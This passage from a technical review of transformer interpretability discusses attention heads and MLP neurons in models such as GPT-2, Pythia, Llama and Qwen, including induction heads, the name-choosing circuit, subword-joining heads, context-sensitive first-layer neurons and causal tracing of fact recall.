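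Part of the decline in attention to nearby tokens could come from heads attending more to the first token. Vig and Belinkov saw little attention to it in the initial layers of GPT-2 Small and much more later. Suppose a head always gives the previous five tokens 60% of the attention that doesn't go to the first token. If the first token's share rises from 10% to 70%, the share of those five falls from 54% to 18%, although the head is just as local when it does something useful. Lad and colleagues don't mention excluding the first token.

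Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token and measured the average distance between the current token and the tokens each head attends to. Distance was greatest in the deepest layers, which supports the trend of distance increasing with depth, but it didn't rise steadily. Layers 0 and 1 had longer distances than layers 2 to 4, probably because many of their heads spread attention widely. Distance also varied a lot between heads in the same layer. The head with the longest average distance, 14.2 tokens, was in layer 5 and attended to words in repeated phrases.

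Average attention distance and the share of attention within five tokens can rank layers differently by how local they are. If a layer has one head that looks only at the previous token and another that looks evenly at the previous 20, their average distance is 5.75 tokens, and 62.5% of their attention falls within five. If both heads in another layer split their attention equally between the tokens three and seven places back, their average distance is shorter, at 5 tokens, but only 50% of their attention falls within five.

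What heads attend to in GPT-2 Small also changes with depth. The five heads that most favour determiners such as "the" are all in the first four layers, and the five that most favour proper nouns are all in the last three. This shift is the closest parallel among heads to the pattern Geva and colleagues found for neurons. Attention followed grammatical links most closely in what Vig and Belinkov call the middle layers, though the highest scores were in layers 2 to 4 of a model with layers numbered 0 to 11.

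That peak may reflect distance more than grammar. Adjacent tokens had a 42% chance of being grammatically linked, compared with 2% for tokens ten apart, and attention spans the shortest distances in layers 2 to 4. Head 11 in layer 4, whose attention best matched grammatical links, attended to the previous token regardless of the sentence.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. Take the meaningless sequence "lamp seven river lamp":

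1. At "seven", a previous-token head in an earlier layer adds the information that the token before was "lamp".
2. At the second "lamp", the induction head looks for a position with this information and finds "seven".
3. It copies "seven" into the stream, which raises that token's score.

The second step depends on the first, so an induction head needs at least one layer of attention below it. Induction heads appear in small models with two attention layers but not in models with one. Olsson and colleagues define these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score. Because the sequence is random, the head can't do this by relying on a memorised phrase.

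They also propose that the same heads match approximately, so that something similar to A leads to something similar to B. In 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread introduced HeadVis, a tool for exploring attention heads. It supports this proposal by showing that approximate matching can be understood as induction on features rather than exact tokens. A head might then match "kitten" to an earlier "cat" because their stream vectors share features, using the same weights it uses to copy random tokens.

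Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced how much additional context improved predictions. For large models, the evidence that these heads produce most of that improvement was only correlational.

### The circuit that chooses between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model scores "Mary" above "John" in 99.3% of such sentences. Working backwards from the model's output, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output along one route with its output for a sentence that has three unrelated names, then measured how much the score gap between "Mary" and "John" changed. They found 26 heads of seven kinds involved in the task.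 The model's layers are numbered 0 to 11.

| Heads | Layers | Where they look | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 duplicate-token | 0, 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Mark the name as repeated |
| 2 previous-token | 2, 4 | One token back | Pass on which token came before |
| 4 induction | 5, 6 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Also mark the name as repeated |
| 4 S-inhibition | 7, 8 | From the final "to" to the second "John" | Steer later heads away from "John" |
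| 3 name-mover | 9, 10 | From "to" to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| 2 negative name-mover | 10, 11 | From "to" to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| 8 backup name-mover | 9–11 | Mostly to the names | Take over if the name-movers fail |

One of the previous-token heads is head 11 in layer 4, which Vig and Belinkov had singled out three years earlier. It also attends to the previous token when the input is random tokens, so its role isn't specific to sentences about names.

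When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the 26 with its average, 87% of the score gap remained. In a separate test of copying, the name-movers' W_OV matrices put the name they were given among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The circuit is still not a complete account. Removing all three name-movers reduced the gap by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A deliberate search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 87% of the original gap. In GPT-2 Medium, some of the heads that directly affect the answer don't attend to either name.

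The order of the layers in this circuit is partly unavoidable, since a head can only use what earlier layers have written. The circuit also ends by copying a word from the text, which is among the most surface-level things a model does.

### Head roles in current models

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, mapped eight functions across the attention heads of six Llama, Qwen and Yi models. They used GPT-4o to break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with a function such as retrieving information, recalling knowledge or calculating. They then trained a probe to identify the function from the heads' outputs, and estimated how much each head contributed to the probe's answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval heads were mostly in the middle layers, and mathematics heads were more common in higher layers.

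To test the labels, Ma and colleagues nearly silenced the heads for one function and counted how many answers stayed about the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, 8% of retrieval answers stayed about the same after they silenced the retrieval heads, compared with 85% after they silenced the same number of random heads. The test was less successful for mathematics. In Llama-3.2-3B, silencing the mathematics heads left more mathematics answers about the same (80%) than silencing random heads did (70%). The roles also overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the retrieval heads disrupted knowledge recall slightly more than silencing the recall heads did.

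The number of heads counted as important for each function depends heavily on the cutoff. With a fixed threshold, inference had the fewest important heads of the eight functions, 3.4% of the total. When Ma and colleagues instead kept the heads ranked above the point where importance levelled off, inference had 139 of the model's 1,024 heads, over twice as many as mathematics. The probe also received each head's output together with the average output of its layer, so some heads' scores may reflect information from other heads in the same layer. The map is therefore more reliable for layers than for single heads.

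Other recent studies find retrieval later in the model. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, almost all the heads that can recall distant tokens are in the second half. These heads are a small minority, and most others rely on nearby tokens or on default targets like the first token. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) places fact-retrieval heads in the middle-to-late layers of Qwen3-8B. These heads attend from the question back to the words "True" and "False" in the prompt. The three studies define retrieval differently, which may partly explain the disagreement with Ma and colleagues.

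An attention head's depth is only loosely related to its role. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) examines questions that need an intermediate answer, such as the state that contains Dallas, before the final one. Of 54 influential heads, 14 mainly affected the intermediate answer, with a median layer of 23, and 9 mainly affected the final answer, with a median layer of 31. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.016), but the other 31 heads affected both answers.

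Averages over a layer can hide differences between its heads. *HydraHead* (2026) compares the outputs of all 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the model's 28 layers contained at least one pair of heads that wrote nearly perpendicular vectors, although the outputs of whole layers changed smoothly with depth. Clark and colleagues had compared where BERT's heads attend and found that heads in the same layer tend to attend similarly. This doesn't necessarily conflict with *HydraHead*, because two heads can attend to the same token and copy different information from it.

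### Heads and neurons compared

| | Attention heads | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| What changes with depth | Attention reaches further; targets shift from determiners to names in GPT-2 | Patterns shift from words and phrases to contexts, then to likely next tokens |
| How sharp the change is | Gradual, with wide variation within a layer | Gradual, with no exact crossover |
| Roles found at several depths | Previous-token, grammar and retrieval heads | Neurons for grammar and for a single last word |
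| Units with a clear role | Many, but most have more than one | A minority in most counts |
| Causal evidence | Strong for small groups of heads on narrow tasks | Mostly weak for single neurons, better for groups |

The row on clear roles needs qualifying, because a head's role in one task is weak evidence about its role in others. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, and estimated that at least 90% of them are polysemantic, meaning they perform several unrelated tasks. A head can therefore act as an induction head on random tokens and do something else in ordinary text. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues studied, induction heads mark a repeated name instead of predicting the next token.

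The causal evidence is stronger for heads than for neurons, partly because heads are larger. A head in GPT-2 Small has 196,608 weights and a neuron has 1,536, so removing one head removes as many weights as removing 128 neurons. The model also has only 144 heads, compared with 36,864 neurons, so it is practical to test every head on a task. It would be fairer to compare one head with a group of neurons. The plural-verb circuit in Pythia-1B, which has one head and 18 neurons, suggests that a small group of neurons can matter as much as a head.

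Attention heads and neurons are most alike near the output. Name-mover heads raise the scores of particular tokens, as prediction neurons do, and negative name-movers lower them, as suppression neurons do. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident, which resembles the explanation for neurons that make years less likely. However, a suppression neuron always lowers the scores of the same set of tokens, while a negative name-mover lowers the score of whichever name it attends to.

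### Do "shallow" and "semantic" apply to heads?

Early heads and early neurons are both often described as local, but in different senses. An early neuron depends mainly on the current token or a short phrase, while a previous-token head looks one place back and copies whatever information is there. That information can concern spelling or meaning, and in a later layer it might include the topic of the whole text.

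Foote and colleagues found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences, whatever the words or topic. An induction head does too, so the original labels fit it no better than they fit the neuron. Unlike the neuron, the induction head also finds the token that came next the first time.

Labeling W_QK and W_OV separately works better, although the two labels often disagree. The fact-retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B are in the middle-to-late layers and supply facts for a logical argument, but their attention pattern seems shallow because they look at two fixed words. The acronym head in GPT-2 has to find the right phrase but needs only a letter from it. Even a complete set of such labels might not form a sequence. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), sorts known heads into four groups, for recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the text,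 reasoning and preparing the answer. It describes the links between the groups as a graph rather than a linear progression.

Some heads move information that is neither shallow nor semantic. Wang and colleagues tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on by changing the names and their order separately. The score gap between the two names was roughly

2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal)

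where each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. With the correct position and an unrelated name, the formula gives a gap of 2.31 in favour of "Mary". With the position reversed and the name correct, it gives −1.32, and the model prefers "John". These heads mostly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and only secondarily which name it was.

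## How attention heads and neurons combine to recognise words, contexts and facts

Neurons depend on attention heads for information about earlier words. Researchers have traced in some detail how the two work together to recognise words split into several tokens, the general context of a text, and facts. In GPT-2, they have also found neurons that control how much an attention head contributes.

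### Joining the pieces of a word

"Anticipation" and "participation" can both end in the pieces "ic", "ipa" and "tion". At "tion", a neuron can tell the two words apart only if attention has brought in information about the first piece, "ant" or "part".

Lad and colleagues looked for heads that do this, which they call subjoiner heads. They compared ordinary 16-token sequences with sequences whose last four tokens form one word, such as "refurbishments" or "circumnavigate". In layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B, head 5 attends from the last piece of such a word mostly to its first piece, and progressively less to each piece after that. The head didn't show this pattern on the ordinary sequences. The comparison shows where the head attends, but not whether any neuron uses the information it copies.

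Kamoda and colleagues found similar heads without running the model on any text. They studied the first attention layer of GPT-2 Small, where the stream at each position is just a token embedding e plus a position embedding p. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, the score that decides how much position i attends to position j is

(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = eᵢWeⱼᵀ + pᵢWpⱼᵀ + eᵢWpⱼᵀ + pᵢWeⱼᵀ

The first term on the right depends only on the two tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues could calculate it for any pair in the 50,257-token vocabulary. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives its highest scores to "sap" and "Al", which would form "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", its top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so the head also matches whole words that form names.

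One comparison of the 12 heads tested whether the tokens each head scores highly come before the current token in web text. A perfect head would score 1 on this test and a random one 0.5. Head 7 had the highest average, 0.88. Head 1 scored 0.40, because it gives its highest scores to copies of the current token, and tokens such as "iens" seldom follow themselves.

The terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens. This helps because a "Peter" 300 words before "Jackson" may match well but probably has nothing to do with it. One of these terms rises steadily towards the current position and another rises and falls in waves, but after the softmax their sum puts most of the weight on the last few tokens.

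The weights don't explain how the head avoids joining nearby words that should stay separate. Kamoda and colleagues say something must switch the mechanism off for words that are already whole, but leave this question for future work. Busigin and Pinter found that GPT-2 takes several layers to rebuild a split word, so the first layer only starts the process.

In Llama-2-7B, Busigin and Pinter repeated their copying test on the individual heads of layer 1. For words with different first pieces, such as "poor" and "error", head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap between the failed split and the successful one, and heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. All three closed 39%, well above the 24% from adding those two results, so they work partly as a group. The effect came from the content the heads copied from the first piece, and copying their attention patterns made almost no difference.

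The vectors from these heads barely resembled the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. The MLP layer does much of the remaining rebuilding. Setting its output to zero at the last piece lowered the similarity between the rebuilt and intact words from 0.95 to 0.78.

Layer 1 attention also plays a role outside split words, but a much smaller one. When Busigin and Pinter ran a comparable test on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the attention output closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words.

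In longer words, the middle pieces pass information from the first piece to the last. Busigin and Pinter took pairs like "anticipation" and "participation" and replaced the streams at the middle pieces of a successful word with those from a failed one. The middle pieces are the same in both words, so the replacement changed only what attention had brought to them from the first piece. The similarity at the last piece fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it.

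Information about a word's first piece can therefore reach its last piece directly, for example through the subjoiner head, or indirectly through the pieces in between. The indirect route needs several attention layers, which helps explain why longer words take more layers to rebuild.

### First-layer neurons that respond to a whole passage

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson shows that neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small can respond to the topic or style of a long passage. Six of that layer's twelve heads spread their attention over many earlier tokens, and this attention depends only weakly on what those tokens are. Gibson approximates the heads' combined effect on a neuron with a weighted sum over the words in the text.

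**Separating position from content.** The attention weight on token xᵢ is approximately

aᵢ = posᵢ · c(xᵢ) / [pos₁ · c(x₁) + pos₂ · c(x₂) + …]

Here posᵢ is the attention that position i would get if every token were the same, and c(xᵢ) is larger for tokens that the head attends to more strongly. The normalisation step before attention mixes the two factors, so the formula is approximate and typically misplaces about 5% of the attention.

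Gibson treats the denominator as a constant. It is a weighted average of c over the text, and an average over many words changes little from one passage to another. Suppose half of all tokens have c = 1, the rest have c = 3, and they occur independently, so the average is 2. The typical deviation is 0.1, or 5%, for a head that attends evenly to 100 tokens, but 0.5, or 25%, for a head that attends evenly to four. This is why the method works only for broad heads. Gibson measures the denominators on one "calibration text" and uses them for every other text.

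**Adding the heads together.** With the denominators fixed, each word contributes a fixed amount to a given neuron through each head. The six heads also have similar position weights, so Gibson replaces these with one shared set. The current token is always "the", at the middle of the longest text the model accepts, because the contributions also depend on the token that is attending. The heads' combined contribution to the neuron's input is then

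pos₁ · g(x₁) + pos₂ · g(x₂) + …

where g(x) is the total contribution of word x through all six heads.

For example, let g be 6 for "colour", 5 for "BBC", −6 for "color" and 0 for everything else, and let each word in a ten-word passage have a weight of 0.1. A passage with "BBC" and "colour", in either order, contributes 1.1. A passage with "BBC" and "color" contributes −0.1, because the two words almost cancel out.

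Gibson calculated g for every word in the vocabulary and kept the neurons for which at least 20 words had a large effect. This left at least 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, most of which had an obvious subject. The words with the largest contributions to one neuron include "Jupiter", "telescope" and "galaxies". Other neurons respond to program code, elections, police reports or the rules of role-playing games. For some neurons, the list of words contained only odd word fragments.

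Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. "Favour", "centre" and "organisation" raise its input, and "favor", "center" and "organization" lower it. But "BBC", "London" and "Melbourne" also raise it, and "Texas" and "baseball" lower it, so the neuron doesn't respond purely to spelling. Gibson used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to label the neurons, and its label for this one was "UK Culture and Governance". Testing the neuron on an article about London in American spelling would help show which description is better.

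The neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so its label can't result from quirks of that text, which is a risk with labels based on top examples.

On 1,000 web texts, the approximate contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. The method is less accurate on texts with an unusual share of common words such as "the" and "of", because some of the six heads attend to these words more or less than to others. The Bible and program code both have unusual denominators, and the method consistently underestimated the Bible's contribution to a neuron for religious text.

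The correlation uses the six heads' contribution to a neuron's input, not the neuron's activation. The current token and the other six heads also affect the input, and either could outweigh this contribution. A neuron might therefore be inactive on some words of a British text even though the six heads' summed contribution is high throughout.

### How far this contradicts "early means shallow"

A first-layer neuron can activate strongly on passages about astronomy that don't end in the same word or share a phrase. A student reading these passages for Geva and colleagues would probably have called the pattern semantic, even though the neuron has only one attention layer below it.

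The neuron's method is fairly shallow, though. Each word adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the words around it, so "not an astronomer" counts as evidence for astronomy. This works for topics and spelling because many separate words indicate them. A sum like this can't capture whether the number "twelve" refers to people, because that depends on how particular words relate to each other.

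Gibson's result is also compatible with the original count of patterns. If 100 of a layer's 3,072 neurons respond to context, a random sample of ten would contain none of them about 72% of the time. With a sample of that size, Geva and colleagues could easily have found only shallow patterns in a first layer with the same share of context neurons.

The main results come from one small model, and models with other designs might give different results. Pythia's first-layer neurons can't respond to context, because they run in parallel with attention. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an amount that depends on position. A head in such a model could prefer one word to another only at some distances, so it may have no fixed c(x). Gibson's preliminary look at Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings, didn't rule this out.

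GPT-2 Small also has only 12 layers. A model with 80 layers has less need to recognise topics in its first layer, though it could still do so if its MLP layers come after attention.

### Recalling a fact about a subject

To complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of", a model has to recognise the bridge and recall where it is. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates how an MLP layer could store this fact. When a feature for the bridge is active, a single large weight can switch on a feature for "in San Francisco".

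A neuron's key would match the Golden Gate Bridge, and its value would add San Francisco to the residual stream. The neuron acts at the word "Bridge", so attention must already have brought "Golden Gate" there. Attention must then move San Francisco from "Bridge" to "of", where the model makes its prediction.

A 2023 study by Geva and colleagues supports the first half of this account. Kamoda and colleagues summarise it as showing that early layers combine the tokens of a subject such as "Beats Music" into one representation. *Mechanistic Indicators* cites the study as evidence that MLP layers are mainly responsible for adding information to that representation.

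Meng and colleagues had developed a method called causal tracing in 2022 to find where this happens. It works like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every layer's output.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, so that the model no longer knows what the sentence is about.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one attention or MLP output at one position to its saved value.
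4. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

If the noise lowers the probability of "San" from 70% to 5%, and restoring one MLP output raises it to 35%, that output has an effect of 30 percentage points. In GPT models, the early MLP layers at the last token of the subject had large effects, which led to the view that these layers store facts.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 17 models, using 100 facts that each model could recall. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B showed the familiar pattern. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, early attention layers had the larger effects. The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen trained further on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the two results are not independent.

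Choe and colleagues got a different answer from a second test, in which they restored the stream but kept the output of either attention or the MLP in its noisy state. In GPT-2 XL and Llama, keeping the early MLP outputs noisy removed much of the benefit, as expected. In the two Qwen-based models, keeping the early attention outputs noisy removed very little. They concluded that the test doesn't suppress attention strongly enough. Other layers may also have supplied the same information.

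They then tried a harsher intervention, taken from Geva and colleagues' 2023 work, that sets the attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers at the subject's last token. After each intervention, they took the model's top 50 tokens and counted how many were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. If 20 of the 50 are close to words such as "Francisco" or "suspension", the score is 40%. By this measure, early attention again mattered more than the MLPs in the Qwen-based models. But the score counts related words, so it doesn't show whether the model could still give the right city.

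### Do early MLP layers store facts?

Tests by Choe and colleagues support the claim that Qwen needs its early attention layers to recall facts, but not their stronger suggestion that it stores factual associations there. A neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge can't activate at "Bridge" unless attention brings information about "Golden Gate" to that token, even if the neuron's output weights encode the right answer. Switching off attention would therefore prevent Qwen from recalling even a fact stored entirely in the MLP weights.

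The same doubt applies to the evidence for MLP layers. Early MLP layers also help to combine the tokens of names and split words, so restoring one layer's output might let the model recognise the subject again while a later layer recalls the fact. Causal tracing measures how much restoring an output helps the model answer correctly, which doesn't show whether that output helped with recognition or recall.

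Single-token subjects could help to separate the two. "Japan" is one token, so there are no pieces to join. If early attention in Qwen mainly joins pieces, it should matter much less for facts about Japan than for facts about the Golden Gate Bridge. Choe and colleagues don't report this comparison in their main results.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) gives a less divided picture. It uses a fast estimate of what would happen if one copied activations between runs, and finds the same two important sites in every language model tested:

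- attention and MLP layers early in the model, at the tokens that name the subject
- attention and MLP layers in the middle and later parts, at the end of the prompt

The two sites fit the account of the bridge, in which the model recognises the subject at the subject's tokens and uses the result at the end of the prompt. Attention and MLP layers both matter at both sites, so asking which of them holds a fact may be the wrong question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images as well as text, has the same two sites, so early MLP layers appear to matter in at least one Qwen model.

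Models that read images provide a test of whether the order matters. *Too Late to Recall* reports that the language models inside three LLaVA systems use early MLP layers to recall facts about a named subject, but the full systems fail to do so when the subject appears in a picture. If a system identifies the pictured subject only after those layers have run, their neurons never receive the subject's identity and can't add facts about it. To test this explanation, the researchers copied early MLP outputs from the text-only model into LLaVA and measured how much factual recall recovered. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recall facts by a similar route whether the subject is named or pictured, so not all image models have this failure.

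These experiments change the output of whole layers, which contain thousands of neurons, so they don't identify a single neuron that stores a fact. A fact could be spread over many neurons.

### Neurons that switch heads off

A neuron can also affect what later heads add to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 Medium, where heads often put most of their attention on the first token of the text. For the median head, the vector it copies from this token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends almost entirely to the first token adds very little.

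A neuron can use this to turn a head down. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 0, "Mary" a score of 2 and "store" a score of 1. An active neuron in an earlier layer then adds a vector to the stream that raises the first token's score to 4:

| Neuron | First token | "Mary" | "store" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| Active | 84% | 11% | 4% |

The head still prefers "Mary" to "store" by the same ratio, but it copies only about a sixth as much from either.

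To find such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues scored each neuron by how strongly it would raise or lower a head's attention to the first token. A positive score suggests that the neuron makes the head's output smaller, and a negative score suggests that it makes the output larger. They then tested the neuron in layer 4 with the highest score for head 0 in layer 5. At random positions in the second half of each text, they removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input and left everything else unchanged. When the neuron had been active, removing its contribution reduced the head's attention to the first token and made the head's output larger. They give five more examples of neurons that decrease or increase a head's output.

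Kamoda and colleagues offer another explanation for the attention to the first token. In GPT-2 Small, the first position embedding has an unusually large variance, and the normalisation step divides by the square root of the variance. If two positions would otherwise both have a score of −100, dividing one score by 20 and the other by 2 gives −5 and −50, so the softmax strongly favours the position with −5. This would make the first token a default target for many heads, even without neurons contributing.

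The two explanations can both be right. Normalisation could make the first token a convenient place for unused attention, and neurons could adjust how much a head sends there in a particular text. Kamoda and colleagues' analysis covers only the first attention layer, which has no neurons below it. Gurnee and colleagues directly changed a neuron and found that the head responded, but their experiment doesn't show how often the model relies on such neurons or what texts activate them.

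If a neuron turns down an attention head that normally brings in information about the subject of a sentence, a later neuron could stop responding to that subject. Projecting the first neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary would miss this effect, as it misses the effect of entropy neurons.

### Why later neurons can respond to more

Each attention layer can add context to the residual stream, and each MLP layer can combine that context with what is already there. A neuron in a later layer can therefore respond to patterns that no first-layer neuron could detect. This is the simplest explanation for the shift that Geva and colleagues observed, from words in early layers to contexts in later ones.

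Early neurons are probably limited less by how far attention reaches than by what the first attention layer can copy, since Gibson's first-layer heads already gather words from a long passage. That layer can copy only embeddings, which are the same wherever a word occurs, so "bank" contributes the same information in "river bank" and "savings bank". By the second attention layer, the residual stream at "bank" may also contain "river" or "savings", so a head can carry the meaning of the phrase to a later position. Further layers can combine that meaning with others. Passing along the pieces of a long word over several layers is a small example of the same process.

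More layers make complex patterns possible, but training determines whether neurons respond to them. Heap and colleagues tested models with random weights, which also had attention in every layer, and found that their features didn't become more complex with depth. Trained models also have some simple neurons in later layers, such as the one in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B that helps to predict what follows "an". That neuron depends mostly on the last word, even though all the information from earlier layers can reach it.
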